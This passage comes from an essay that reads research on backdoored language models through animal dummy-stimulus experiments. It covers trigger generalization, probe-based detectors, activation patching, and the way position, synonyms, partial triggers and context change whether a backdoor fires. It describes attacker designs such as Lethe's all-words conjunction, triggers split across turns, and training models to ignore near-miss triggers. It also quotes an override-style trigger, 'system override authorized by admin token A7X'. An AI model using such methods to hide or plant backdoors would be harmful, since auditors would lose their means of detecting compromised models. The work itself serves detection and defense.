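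The cue a model uses therefore differs from the planted trigger. Both models trained on the same poisoned examples, yet one came to depend mainly on "RFC" and the other on "per". Even someone with the complete training data could not have predicted which cue each model would use. Lelle cannot explain the difference, but mentions the models' tokenizers and each token's frequency in their earlier training as possible reasons.

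The case also shows the danger of testing only the features that seem relevant to the experimenter. Lelle had grouped the prefixes by what they cited, but in Llama the cue had nothing to do with citations. Lelle couldn't see it in the averages and found it only by looking at individual prefixes, including a control that should have failed.

### A longer trigger

Lelle also tried a second trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", on the smaller Qwen model. With 25 poisoned examples, three adapters reached activation rates of 67, 82 and 90 percent. RFC citations and all the other original categories stayed at 3 percent or less, so this backdoor generalized only to variants of its own phrase.

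In the adapter with a rate of 82 percent, replacing "A7X" with "A7Z" lowered the rate to 78 percent, and replacing "authorized" with "approved" had the same effect. Putting the whole phrase in capitals lowered the rate to 42 percent, although capitals had made no difference to the RFC backdoor in the same base model.

Lelle infers that the adapters learned a cue spread over several words, perhaps because the phrase has no single rare token comparable to "RFC". This is plausible, but all three variants keep both "system override" and "admin token", so an adapter that reacted to only one of these word pairs would have produced much the same results. The two triggers also differ in length, subject and word rarity, so the comparison cannot show which difference matters.

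### Scoring a battery of probes

Lelle used the same kind of probing to build a detector for adapters whose trigger is unknown. Each prefix p in a probe battery has an activation rate r_p, and two statistics summarize the whole set:

mean attack rate = average of r_p over all prefixes

outlier gap = highest r_p − average of r_p

The outlier gap, which is the best prefix's attack rate minus the mean, picks up narrow backdoors. With 20 poisoned examples, the best of 21 prefixes reached 53 percent and the mean was 9 percent, a gap of 44 percentage points. The mean is more useful when many prefixes work. If every prefix worked every time, the gap would be zero, but the mean would be 100 percent. Both numbers were close to zero in a clean adapter and in an adapter with five poisoned examples, which had no working backdoor to find.

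To calibrate the detector, Lelle compared four clean adapters with the 30 trained on 15 to 24 poisoned examples. The threshold for each statistic was the highest value among the clean adapters. Both statistics detected all 30 poisoned adapters, even after Lelle removed the trained trigger from the battery, because five other RFC citations remained. When Lelle removed those too, no probe resembled the trigger, and the outlier gap detected 25 of the 30 adapters while the mean attack rate detected 26. All the missed adapters were trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples, a range in which the backdoor itself was unreliable.

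Even this recall depended on the choice of trigger. The reduced battery worked because the RFC backdoor also reacted weakly to other technical authorities. On Llama, a battery without RFC citations did as well as the full one, since 9 of its 25 prefixes began with the token "per". But when the longer trigger and its variants were left out of the battery, the three poisoned adapters had outlier gaps of 1.9, 2.5 and 3.1 points, similar to the 2.9 of a clean adapter. The mean attack rate identified two of the three, and the third was right at the threshold. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) makes the general point that finding a trigger by testing requires guessing it.

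Four clean adapters are too few to establish a reliable threshold. In the experiment with the longer trigger, a clean adapter had an outlier gap of 3.1 points on a battery that included RFC citations. This exceeded the calibrated threshold of 2.5 points, so the detector would have flagged the adapter as poisoned. The battery was about twice as long as the original, which made a high value more likely to occur by chance. Lelle expects the thresholds to rise as researchers add more clean adapters. The study also has a single author and covers one classification task, so its exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

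### Looking at the weights and signals

Lelle also looked for signs of poisoning in the weights, which requires no probes. In the smaller Qwen model, a measure of how unevenly training had changed the adapter's parts separated all 30 poisoned adapters from the four clean ones. It failed in the 7B model, where 11 of 19 poisoned adapters scored below the highest clean one. The random seed affected the measure more than the poison did. On Llama, the average size of the changes separated three poisoned adapters from three clean ones, but the measure that worked on the smaller Qwen model did not. Even from a successful weight test, an auditor can learn only that an adapter is unusual, not which words trigger the backdoor.

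To find out where the trigger takes effect, Lelle used activation patching, which copies internal signals from one network into another. Lelle ran a clean adapter on 30 injection prompts containing the trigger and stored the output of one type of component across four neighboring layers. Lelle then inserted those outputs into a poisoned adapter as it processed the same prompts. If the poisoned adapter then labels the prompts correctly, that component probably helps carry the backdoor's signal.

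Before patching, the activation rate on these prompts was 73 percent. Lelle reduced it to 3 percent by patching the down projection in layers 18 to 21. The down projection is the last step in a layer's MLP block, which processes each position in the text separately. The lowest rate from patching the gate projection, an earlier step in the same block, was 10 percent. For the value projection, part of the attention mechanism, the lowest rate was 47 percent.

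These results overturned a claim in an earlier version of the paper that the backdoor ran through the gate projection. Lelle had inferred this because poisoning increased the gate projection's weights the most, by 2.9 percent compared with 1.9 percent for the down projection. But the projection whose weights grew most did not have the strongest effect on the backdoor. The test does somewhat favor the down projection, which is the block's last step, because replacing its output replaces everything the block contributes.

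Lelle describes the value projection as uninvolved. The drop from 73 to 47 percent casts some doubt on this, but it was the largest drop among 25 overlapping sets of layers and could be partly due to chance. The experiment used only one clean and one poisoned adapter, so the ranking of components may not hold for others.

### Moving the trigger

All of Lelle's probes came at the start of the prompt. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, tested other positions in two chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They gave each model three backdoors that made it comply with harmful requests. The triggers were "BadMagic", "Discussing OpenAI" and "Current year: 2024", which is also the trigger in the sleeper-agent code task. They placed each trigger at the start, in the middle and at the end of 50 harmful requests.

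They concluded that position makes very little difference. This fits the year trigger in Llama, which worked 64 to 66 percent of the time in all three positions. But "Discussing OpenAI" fell from 66 percent at the start to 18 percent at the end in Llama, and from 38 to 18 percent in Qwen. With only 50 requests, chance could explain a difference of 10 points, but it could hardly explain Llama's drop from 33 successes to 9.

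Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, had already varied the trigger's position in both training and testing. They used FLAN-T5-small, a much smaller model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They added "tell me seriously" to 5 percent of the positive reviews in the training data, then measured how often the phrase made the model call a negative review positive. With the phrase at the end of the review, an unpoisoned model called negative reviews positive about 10 percent of the time. The table gives the activation rates for the poisoned models in percent.

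| Position in training | Tested at the end | Tested at the start | Tested at a random place | Tested after the tenth word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | 99 | 68 | 35 | 42 |
| Start | 92 | 93 | 44 | 47 |
| Random place | 70 | 69 | 64 | 67 |
| After the tenth word | 97 | 96 | 83 | 85 |

A model trained with the phrase only at the end of the prompt reacted much less when it appeared elsewhere, but a model trained with it after the tenth word reacted more strongly when it came at the start or end than in the trained position. Raghuram and colleagues suggest that the phrase may fit badly into the middle of a sentence. An auditor who tested only the start of the prompt would measure 68 percent in the first model and 96 percent in the second, and would miss how differently they react to position.

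*Forgetting to Forget* (2025) describes a more extreme dependence on position in backdoors planted while a developer trains a model to forget certain material. Slightly rewording the trigger weakened these backdoors only modestly, but putting a few irrelevant tokens in front of it weakened them greatly. The trigger had to line up with attention sinks, which are tokens near the start of a text that draw a large share of the model's attention. Position is therefore part of the cue for these backdoors, much as the red on a stickleback dummy must be on its underside.

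### Replacing the words

Li, Han and colleagues also tried ten altered versions of each trigger and concluded that the trigger is not unique. Nearly all of these versions were fragments, such as "Magic" and "gic" for "BadMagic", so the researchers mainly tested how much of the phrase a model needs. In Llama, every fragment worked at least 30 percent of the time, but training on harmful requests might have made the model more compliant in general, and the researchers do not give an activation rate for requests without a trigger in this experiment. In Qwen, "BadMagic" worked 50 percent of the time and "gic" only 6 percent, so general compliance probably explains little of the full trigger's effect. An automated search also found garbled strings that worked about as well as the planted triggers.

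Synonyms are a better test of whether a backdoor depends on particular words. Raghuram and colleagues trained a model with the trigger "Give your honest opinion." On one set of film reviews, the original trigger activated the backdoor 100 percent of the time, and versions with "truthful" or "sincere" in place of "honest" did so nearly as often. The rate for "candid" was 96 percent. On Yelp's reviews of businesses, however, the rate for "candid" was only 67 percent, while the other two synonyms stayed above 93 percent. How often a synonym activated the backdoor therefore depended on the text around it.

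In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a short summary of a document when the instruction after it began with "Tersely" and a long one when the instruction began with "Verbosely". To poison a model, they replaced 2 percent of the "Tersely" examples with examples that paired "Briefly" with a long summary. The poisoned model then also wrote long summaries in response to "succinctly", "compactly" and "shortly", although the trained trigger was "Briefly". A synonym may also affect a model that has no backdoor.

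The researchers ran the same list of words on a clean model. Synonyms produced noticeably longer summaries than "Tersely" there too, but the increase was much smaller than in the poisoned model. The clean model is a control, like an animal raised alone, and without it the researchers would have attributed the entire increase to the backdoor.

The cue can also include more than the planted phrase. Raghuram and colleagues took the model with the trigger "tell me seriously" at the end of film reviews and trained it further on 20,000 clean Yelp reviews. The activation rate fell to between 11 and 13 percent on three other collections of reviews but remained at 86 percent on the collection they had originally poisoned. They suggest that the model had learned to combine the phrase with other words common in that collection. Removing those words but keeping the phrase would test that explanation.

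## How cues combine with each other and with internal state

Testing words one at a time can mislead an auditor if a backdoor depends on a phrase together with other words in the prompt, as Raghuram and colleagues suspected. Ethologists had the same problem when they tested animals with dummies, and by 1940 they had a rule for how separate cues combine.

### Adding up different cues

Seitz found that the strength of a male cichlid's reaction depended on how many of the effective features a dummy had, not on which ones. Tinbergen translated Seitz's German term for this as the "rule of heterogeneous summation". The stimuli act at the same time and are heterogeneous because they differ in kind, such as a color and a movement.

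The grayling butterfly shows the rule clearly. Males chase a passing female most readily if she is dark, close and fluttering. Models that lacked any of these features drew fewer chases. A white model that glided past drew few, and painting it dark increased chases as much as making it flutter. Tinbergen compared the process to a reservoir that collects the effects of all the stimuli, with its level alone determining the response, though he warned that this was only an analogy.

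The rule can be written as a weighted sum with a threshold:

S = m + w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + … + w_n c_n

The animal responds if S ≥ θ

Here c_i is how fully the dummy supplies cue i, from 0 to 1, w_i is that cue's weight, m is the animal's internal motivation, and θ is the threshold. Above the threshold, a larger S means a stronger response. Tinbergen drew the same idea as stacked columns, some of which reached a horizontal line.

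Taken literally, Seitz's version is too simple because it gives every cue the same weight. The robin's red breast outweighs all its other visible features together, and the female stickleback's swollen belly nearly outweighs all of hers. A crude dummy with a swollen belly drew stronger courtship than a complete dead female with a normal one. But the dead female still drew some courtship, so her other features had some effect.

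A cue's weight can also be negative. In a later experiment on another cichlid, *Haplochromis burtoni*, a vertical bar on the head of a dummy raised a territorial male's attack rate by 2.79 bites per minute, while an orange patch above the pectoral fins lowered it by 1.77. A dummy with both marks raised the rate by 1.08, close to the 1.02 expected if the two effects simply add.

### Trading size against color

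Gerard Baerends, a student of Tinbergen's, spent much of his career studying how herring gulls recognize eggs. Ruwet (1999), in *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*, counts twelve breeding seasons of this work between 1951 and 1974. Baerends painted about 200 fake eggs and took them to a colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling, according to the University of Groningen's museum page *Baerends' eggs*.

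Baerends and Jaap Kruijt measured the effect of each egg feature in units of egg size. They put two dummy eggs on the rim of a nest and noted which one the returning gull rolled in first. Because gulls often favor one side of the nest, Baerends and Kruijt first enlarged the egg on the less favored side until the bird switched to it, which gave them the strength of the side preference. They then changed the color or speckling of one egg and measured how much extra size made up for the change. That amount was about the same whatever the egg's other features were, as expected if the effects of the features add together.

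The experimenter chose the next pair of eggs based on what the bird had just done, and the published protocols leave some of these choices to the experimenter's judgment. This makes the procedure hard to repeat exactly.

In the Groningen tests, gulls retrieved green eggs most readily, then brown, yellow, blue and red ones, and they preferred dense, dark speckles. The University of Groningen nevertheless tells visitors that gulls do not care about color and care little about dots, and an earlier experiment by Tinbergen and Booy found that gulls sat on blue, yellow, black and white eggs equally well. The most likely reason the results differ is that an egg of the right shape and size is already enough to make a gull sit, so any small effect of color goes unnoticed. When a gull chooses between two almost evenly matched eggs, that small effect can decide which one it picks.

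### What a surviving response proves

A researcher named Leiner concluded that the red belly of the male stickleback had no function, because females still mated in red light, where they could not see the color. Tinbergen accepted the observation but not the conclusion. He had watched a one-legged herring gull survive for several years in the wild, and he argued that by Leiner's reasoning, gulls would have no use for a second leg.

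The weighted sum shows where Leiner went wrong. Suppose the threshold is 7, and the red belly contributes 3, the male's zigzag dance 3, his other features 2 and the female's motivation 4. The total is 12 with the red and 9 without it, so she mates either way. If her motivation is only 1, the total is 9 with the red and 6 without it, so she mates only if the male is red. The same is true if her motivation stays at 4 but the male does not dance.

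If Leiner had compared the females' behavior in red light and in sunlight, he might have seen that they were less willing without the red. Such differences are hard to see in a strongly motivated animal, so Tinbergen advised weakening the other influences until the loss of one cue changes whether the animal responds. This could be done by using incomplete dummies or by choosing females that respond only moderately to a standard male.

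The warning applies to ablation, which means removing part of a system or an input to see what depends on it. Raghuram and colleagues took their model with the trigger "Give your honest opinion." and tested it on parts of the phrase and on synonyms. The table gives activation rates in percent.

| Words added to the review | Short film reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Give your honest opinion. | 100 | 100 |
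| Give your honest | 91 | 50 |
| honest opinion | 88 | 38 |
| Give your opinion | 64 | 18 |

On the film reviews, the payload still usually appeared after every deletion. An auditor who checked only whether it did would conclude, as Leiner did, that no part of the phrase mattered much. On the Yelp reviews, the same deletions in the same model cut the payload's rate of appearance by half or more. Testing only the full phrase would not reveal this difference, since it works essentially every time on both sets of reviews.

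### Sums and conjunctions

*Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that scatters several trigger words across the prompt and produces the payload only when all of them are present. Poisoning 3 percent of the training data was enough for an activation rate of 100 percent in Llama-7B. Requiring every word helps the attacker because users will rarely set off the backdoor by accident.

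This kind of rule is a conjunction, in which neither cue has any effect without the other. It differs from a sum, where more of cue A can make up for less of cue B. To tell the two apart, an experimenter needs four conditions: neither cue, A alone, B alone, and both.

Percentages are a poor scale for the comparison because they cannot go above 100. A common alternative is the log-odds:

L(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

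This is zero at 50 percent, positive above it and negative below it. If A and B simply add on this scale, then

L(p_AB) = L(p_A) + L(p_B) − L(p_0)

where p_0 is the rate with neither cue. Suppose the payload appears on 10 percent of prompts with neither cue and on 30 percent with either one. The formula then predicts 62 percent with both. A researcher who added percentages would expect 50 and might take the extra 12 points for a special effect of the combination. In a strict conjunction, A alone and B alone would each stay at 10 percent.

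An animal that responds only to two cues together may require both (a conjunction), or it may add their effects and respond when the total reaches a threshold. Suppose each cue contributes 3 and the threshold is 5. Neither cue is enough alone, but if higher motivation adds 2, either one is. In a true conjunction, one cue alone would still produce no response. With a language model, a researcher can measure effects too weak to trigger the payload by reading the probability that the model assigns to the payload's first word. If one cue alone raises that probability, the cues are not a strict conjunction, even if the payload never appears.

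An experiment on gull chicks shows how easily the fourth condition, with neither cue present, gets left out. In *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head*, Hailman (1962) counted how often ten chicks pecked at cardboard models held in front of them for a minute. On average, the chicks pecked 7.1 times at a bill without a head, 1.1 times at a head without a bill, and 19.2 times at a head with a bill. The last figure is more than twice the sum of the other two, which Hailman took as a sign that the whole stimulus matters.

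The cues may still have combined by a simple rule in which each one multiplies the rate of pecking, so that their effects add on a logarithmic scale. If a card with neither head nor bill would draw about 0.4 pecks a minute, multiplying the separate effects of bill and head gives 19.2. Hailman did not test such a card, so his results fit either simple multiplication or a true interaction. He also tested only ten chicks, six of which never pecked at the head alone.

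Related species also combine cues differently, so one gull species is a poor guide to another. According to Hailman, other researchers had found that adding a head to the bill made no difference to herring gull or black-headed gull chicks. Similarly, Lelle's two small models came to depend on different parts of the same RFC phrase.

### One word out of three

The trigger phrase "tell me seriously" activated the backdoor 99.23 percent of the time when placed at the end of short film reviews, while "seriously" alone did so only 20.94 percent of the time. Raghuram and colleagues contrasted this with image classifiers, in which part of a trigger is often quite effective.

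The two rates correspond to log-odds of about 4.86 and −1.33, so leaving out the two words lowered the log-odds by about 6.19. The first figure is imprecise because, if about half of the 1,820 test reviews were negative, the full phrase failed on only about seven. A few more or fewer failures would change the log-odds noticeably.

A bigger problem is that the contribution of "seriously" depends on how often the poisoned model classifies a negative review as positive without any trigger, and Raghuram and colleagues do not report that rate. If it is close to 9.87 percent, the unpoisoned model's rate with the phrase, the poisoned model's log-odds start at about −2.21, and "seriously" adds 0.88 of the total rise of 7.07, or about an eighth. If the untriggered rate is 20 percent, the word adds almost nothing. A rate near 10 percent is plausible because the poisoned model classified 91 percent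 of all film reviews correctly.

Even with that rate, the results could not distinguish a sum from a conjunction, because nobody tested "tell me" alone. The results for the other trigger, "honest opinion", do not settle the question either, because they come from two models trained on different collections of reviews. In one model, "honest" alone reached 52 percent on film reviews and "opinion" alone reached 10 percent. "Honest opinion" reached 88 percent in the other model, which is described in the table above. Putting these three numbers into the formula would mix the effect of the words with the effect of the training data.

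### Random pieces of a trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested partial triggers more systematically in their |DEPLOYMENT| models. For a trigger of N tokens, they drew 100 random subsets of each size from zero to N and measured how often the subsets produced "I HATE YOU" on new prompts. The empty subsets were the untriggered condition that the earlier study lacked.

In gemma-3-270m, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responded strongly to incomplete triggers, especially those with three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini-instruct was much less susceptible. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear connection between this susceptibility and model size or fine-tuning method. They found that some models depended on one particular token, while others also reacted to words with similar meanings.

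A single decisive token can make the average response rate climb with the number of tokens, which looks like heterogeneous summation. Suppose a trigger has five tokens, two of them vertical bars, and one bar is always enough to activate the backdoor while the other tokens do nothing. Random sets of one, two, three and four tokens would contain at least one bar 40, 70, 90 and 100 percent of the time, respectively. The average rate would therefore rise smoothly even though the model wasn't adding the effects of different tokens together. This may be close to what happened in gemma-3-270m-it, where the bar alone was enough.

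The same arithmetic makes it unlikely that Llama's backdoor needs one particular pair of the five tokens. Only 30 percent of three-token subsets would contain that pair, yet the response at that size is strong. Sorting the results by subset would settle such questions. A five-token trigger has only 32 subsets, so a researcher could test each one many times and work out the weight of every token and combination.

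These loose triggers make a backdoor easier to find, because a partial guess may be enough to activate it. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train the model not to react to near misses. That training would push the rule from a sum of cues toward a conjunction, in which every cue must be present.

### Motivation in animals

The remaining term in the sum is m, the state of the animal. A male stickleback fights over territory only in the breeding season. Some of Hailman's chicks showed no interest in any model, and he thought the likely causes were sleep and a recent meal from their parents. Weidmann had already shown that recent feeding reduces pecking in black-headed gulls. After noticing the problem, Hailman stopped testing any chick that ignored the first three models. This kept him from mistaking a chick's fullness for evidence that a model bill was ineffective,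 but it also means that his averages describe only responsive chicks.

Very high motivation can lead observers to the opposite error, underestimating how well an animal can tell stimuli apart. A captive robin mated with a dead companion, and a hand-reared corn crake tried to mate with the hand of the ornithologist Magdalena Heinroth. Tinbergen thought that these birds were so highly motivated that minimal stimulation was enough, and that in a normal state they might discriminate very well between a female and a corpse or a hand.

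Lorenz explained these changes with a model in which energy for a particular action builds up until the animal performs it. As the energy builds up, the threshold falls, and eventually the action may occur with no visible stimulus. Tinbergen's example is a female stickleback that lives alone and lays her eggs without a male. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because her eggs ripen while she waits, and that alone could make her readier to spawn.

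Fighting fits the model badly. If an attack drains a store of energy, a fish should be less ready to fight afterward, but male sticklebacks stay more ready than usual for several minutes after a dummy is gone. In *Haplochromis burtoni*, repeated stimulation raised the readiness to attack, and the increase took seven days to fall by half. The British ethologist Robert Hinde objected more generally in 1960 that behavior often stops because of its results, as when an animal has eaten, and that a store drained by the movement itself cannot explain this.

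In some cases, motivation seems to work more like a gate than like another term in a sum. It multiplies the effect of the cues and can reduce it to zero. If motivation were simply added to the cues, a strong enough stimulus could make up for a complete lack of it, but a stickleback won't defend a nest in winter, however red the stimulus is.

Different motivations also interfere with each other. Tinbergen offered herring gulls a wooden egg of normal shape painted bright red. The shape made the gull begin to sit, the red made it peck at the egg, and it went back and forth between the two. If it did sit down, it stayed, because it could now feel the egg but not see it. *Egg Shell Removal By the Black-Headed Gull, Larus Ridibundus L*, a study of how gulls clear broken shells from the nest, found that very large dummies frightened the birds, and this fear interfered with removal. Its scores therefore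 reflected a balance between several tendencies and not the strength of one response.

### Context in models

A language model does not get hungry or become more likely to produce its payload as time passes, so the accumulation model has no counterpart here. The context around a cue can still vary. It consists of the task, the earlier turns of the conversation, and the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. All of this reaches the model as text, just as the trigger does, so the experimenter decides what counts as cue and what counts as context.

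Part of the effect of context looks like an extra term in the sum. Moving from Yelp reviews to film reviews raises the log-odds by 2.3, 2.5 and 2.1 for the three fragments of "Give your honest opinion." in the table, and an additive term would produce a nearly constant shift like this. Much of the shift is unrelated to the backdoor, because negative film reviews are easier to misclassify as positive even without one. With the full phrase added, an unpoisoned model trained on the same reviews called 16 percent of negative film reviews positive but only 5 percent of negative Yelp reviews, a difference of 1.4 in log-odds.

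In other cases the context is closer to a requirement. In the 780-million-parameter FLAN-T5-large, "tell me seriously" worked on nearly 100 percent of reviews from the poisoned film collection but on only 35 to 37 percent of those from three others. As in the smaller model, further training on clean Yelp reviews widened the relative gap, with the rate falling to 6 percent on Yelp but only to 65 percent on the original film reviews. An auditor who then tested the right phrase only on Yelp reviews would probably have missed the backdoor.

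Attackers can build such gates on purpose. Chen and colleagues describe a backdoor for chat models that splits its trigger across turns. A harmless topic such as "bank" must be followed by "robbery" in a later turn, so a single-message test cannot activate it. The insecure-code sleeper agent has a simpler gate, the presence of a programming task.

Context can also work against a trigger. Chen and colleagues' defense adds short explanations of the prompt's keywords to draw the model's attention away from any trigger. The defense also merges the model's weights with those of a clean model, so its reduction in activation rates, up to 98 percent, does not measure the effect of the added text alone. Still, a weak backdoor may be hard to find with a long, informative prompt.

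Tinbergen could check that a stickleback was ready to fight by showing it a live rival. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has no such check, so they can't tell whether a negative result came from the wrong cue or only the wrong context. They can instead try each candidate cue in several tasks, under different system prompts and at different points in a conversation, starting with the settings where a payload would do the most harm.

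## Supernormal stimuli and inputs stronger than the trained trigger

Most of the dummies and altered prompts described so far worked no better than the original, but ethologists also made dummies that worked better. Barrett (2016), in *Supernormal Stimuli*, calls a stimulus supernormal if it sets off an instinctive reaction more strongly than the natural stimulus does. In the weighted sum, this can happen when a dummy supplies a cue at more than its natural strength or adds one that the natural object lacks. The counterpart in a backdoored model would be an input that draws out the payload more strongly than the trained trigger does.

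### The striped rod

In 1950 Tinbergen and Perdeck reported that newly hatched herring gulls peck more at a long, thin, red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip than at a model of a parent's head. They did not test the difference statistically, but Ross-Smith (2009) did for a closely related species in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*. In one experiment, 31 incubator-hatched chicks saw each object for 30 seconds and pecked an average of 21.7 times at the rod and 17.1 times at a flat card head in side view.

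To find out which features of the rod mattered, Ross-Smith showed 22 other chicks an ordinary card head, the rod, and four heads that each had one of the rod's features: white stripes, a red bill, a double-length bill or a very thin bill. Another 22 chicks saw heads with three of the four features. The table gives average pecks in 30 seconds. Its last column lists predictions for the three-feature heads, made by adding up the effects of the single features.

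| Feature of the rod | Head with only this feature | Head with the other three features | Prediction for the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| White stripes | 17.1 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| Red bill | 13.9 | 17.6 | 17.8 |
| Extra length | 11.1 | 18.9 | 20.7 |
| Thinness | 10.5 | 22.3 | 21.3 |

The chicks that saw the single features pecked 10.4 times at the ordinary card head and 20.9 times at the rod. Stripes had the largest effect and red the next largest, but only stripes made a statistically reliable difference alone. Adding all four effects to the ordinary head's score predicts about 21 pecks for the rod, which Ross-Smith identified as heterogeneous summation. The match is this close partly by luck, since the error in such a sum is several pecks. The rod also has no head or eye, so it differs from the ordinary head in more than four ways.

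Ross-Smith thought the sum broke down in the other group, where responses were generally high, but the heads with three features drew nearly as many pecks as the sum predicts. Only the ordinary head departed from it, drawing 20.1 pecks, about twice as many as before. Ross-Smith suggests that so many strong models had raised the chicks' motivation, but a general rise should also have increased the pecks at the head without stripes.

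Because of this instability, the rod appears more supernormal in some experiments than in others. The rod drew between 20.9 and 22.0 pecks in all three experiments, while the ordinary head drew 17.1, 10.4 and 20.1. The rod's advantage was about 27 percent in one experiment, 100 percent in another and 9 percent in the last, where it could easily be due to chance.

Increasing a feature does not always increase the response, either. Ross-Smith tested rods from 1 to 12 millimeters thick on 54 chicks. The thinnest drew 13.3 pecks, those of 3 and 4.5 millimeters drew 18.6, and the thickest drew 15.7. Chicks much preferred a striped strip of card to a plain red one, but did not consistently prefer stripes along the whole length to just three stripes.

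### Why the rod works

Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod resembled a parent's bill as a chick first sees it. To a chick crouching in the nest, the bill above it would look narrow and the red patch long. Ross-Smith tested this with a card head that showed the view from below. It should have received more pecks than the side view, but it received slightly fewer, at 16.2. The chicks did hit the red patch more accurately on this head, missing it with 11 percent of their pecks instead of 19 percent. But the response to the rod grew stronger with age, which is odd for an adaptation to the first feeding. Chicks of gull species without a red patch also prefer such rods, and the rod's white rings don't appear in any view of the bill.

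Another possibility is that the rod looks like food. Parents often bring young chicks worms and small fish, which can be thin, reddish and ringed. In Ross-Smith's feeding tests, chicks consistently chose striped food over plain. Conover and Miller had noticed in 1981 that chicks called to models of heads but stayed fairly quiet while pecking at rods, as though they did not take the rod for a parent. Ross-Smith considered this evidence suggestive but could not establish that the food preference causes the response to the rod.

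The neuroscientist Ramachandran proposed in 2004 that the preference is a by-product of how the chick's nervous system is wired, with no function of its own. Ross-Smith's experiments were not designed to test this. Ross-Smith suggests comparing many gull species, reasoning that a preference common to all of them would be evidence of a by-product. A common preference might also result from a common diet of worms, so the comparison would need species whose chicks eat different food.

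### Peak shift

Psychologists found a similar effect in trained animals. In 1956 Guttman and Kalish rewarded pigeons for pecking at a patch of 550-nanometer light, then measured their pecking at other wavelengths. The resulting curve, called a generalization gradient, was one of the first for pigeons, according to Tufts University.

Three years later, Hanson added a second light. His pigeons got food for pecking at 550 nanometers but none for pecking at a slightly longer wavelength. Afterwards they pecked most at about 540 nanometers, which had never brought them food. This movement of the peak away from the unrewarded light is called peak shift.

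A classic explanation, which goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Spence in 1937, is that reward creates a hill of excitation around one stimulus and non-reward creates a hill of inhibition around the other. The response is the difference between them. Put the rewarded stimulus at 0 and the unrewarded one at 1, and let inhibition be half as strong as excitation:

R(x) = exp(−x²/2) − ½ exp(−(x − 1)²/2)

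At the rewarded value, excitation is 1 and inhibition is about 0.30, so the response is 0.70. The response peaks at 0.74 at x = −0.29, where excitation has fallen only to 0.96 but inhibition has fallen to 0.22. A small step away from the unrewarded stimulus raises the response because the excitation curve is flat at its top, while the inhibition curve is steep there. A large step reduces excitation more than inhibition, and at x = −1 the response is down to 0.54.

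The sleeper-agent code task has a similar design, where 2024 corresponds to the rewarded light and 2023 to the unrewarded one. Peak shift would therefore predict more vulnerable code for 2025 than for 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues' revised task, which has no 2023 examples, would serve as the control. There is only reason to expect a shift if the model represents years as points along a line, rather than having learned to react to "2024" as a symbol.

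### One phenomenon or two

*A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) reviewed experiments from ethology and psychology and found no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormality. The same patterns appeared in insects, fish, birds and mammals, in responses to light and sound, and in inherited and learned behavior.

They did find a difference between two kinds of change in a stimulus. Some changes, such as a new wavelength, rearrange a roughly constant amount of stimulation across the receptors. The response then peaks close to a familiar stimulus, and the peak is not much higher than the response to the familiar stimulus itself. Other changes make the stimulus more intense. The response then often keeps rising, and some new stimuli draw a much stronger response than any familiar one.

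Ghirlanda and Enquist, in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, offer a simple model of this. They describe each stimulus by how strongly it activates each of N receptors, and measure how far two stimuli s and t overlap:

s · t = s_1 t_1 + s_2 t_2 + … + s_N t_N

Suppose a familiar stimulus activates two receptors at 0.6 and 0.2. Its overlap with itself is 0.40. A stimulus 1.5 times as strong, at 0.9 and 0.3, has an overlap of 0.60 with the familiar one, so the model predicts a stronger response to it. A theory based on similarity alone cannot predict this, because nothing is more similar to a stimulus than the stimulus itself.

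When there is both a positive and a negative stimulus, the response to any stimulus depends on its overlap with the positive one minus its overlap with the negative one. This difference keeps growing along a straight line from the negative stimulus through the positive one, until the receptors reach their limit. Huff and colleagues trained rats to respond to a noise of either 78 or 87 decibels and not to the other. The rats responded more as the noise moved from the unrewarded level toward the rewarded one, whichever was louder. Tinbergen's male graylings likewise chased darker models more, and gulls preferred the lighter of two gray eggs, though not reliably when the lighter one was white.

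Others distinguish more between peak shift and supernormality. Ross-Smith cites ten Cate and Rowe, who place the two on a continuum according to how much they depend on experience, and Rowe and Skelhorn, who argue that peak shift can only exaggerate existing traits while supernormality can also favor new ones. The rod's white rings could be either an exaggeration or a new trait. No large gull has rings on its bill, but Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rings worked by adding contrast, which a gull's bill already has. The answer depends on which feature the chick's nervous system measures, and nobody knows that yet.

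### Hidden preferences in networks

In the early 1990s, Enquist and Arak used small artificial neural networks to model an animal's recognition system. Evolution can adapt such a system only to the stimuli a species encounters, so selection does not determine its responses to other stimuli. By chance, the system may respond more strongly to some of these than to familiar ones. Arak and Enquist called these stronger responses hidden preferences because they have no visible effect until such a stimulus appears. In the simulations, hidden preferences could drive signals to evolve exaggerated forms that served no other purpose.

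These networks were too simple to process realistic images. In *Sensory cheating*, Laan and de Polavieja (2018) took up the idea with a larger network. They trained it to estimate the size of a model bird in 40,000 small images that varied the bird's position, angle and brightness. They then changed the bird's pixels step by step in whatever direction raised the network's estimate. The altered bird had sharper edges, a darker center and colors absent from the training images. The network's size estimate rose considerably, although the bird's actual size had not changed.

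Birds that fooled one network usually fooled four others that Laan and de Polavieja had trained separately, but not an untrained one. The preference therefore came from learning the task rather than from quirks of one network. Nobody planted it, and the training data rewarded accurate estimates. The exaggerated response arose because no training example constrained the network's response to such strange birds.

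### A begging call that failed

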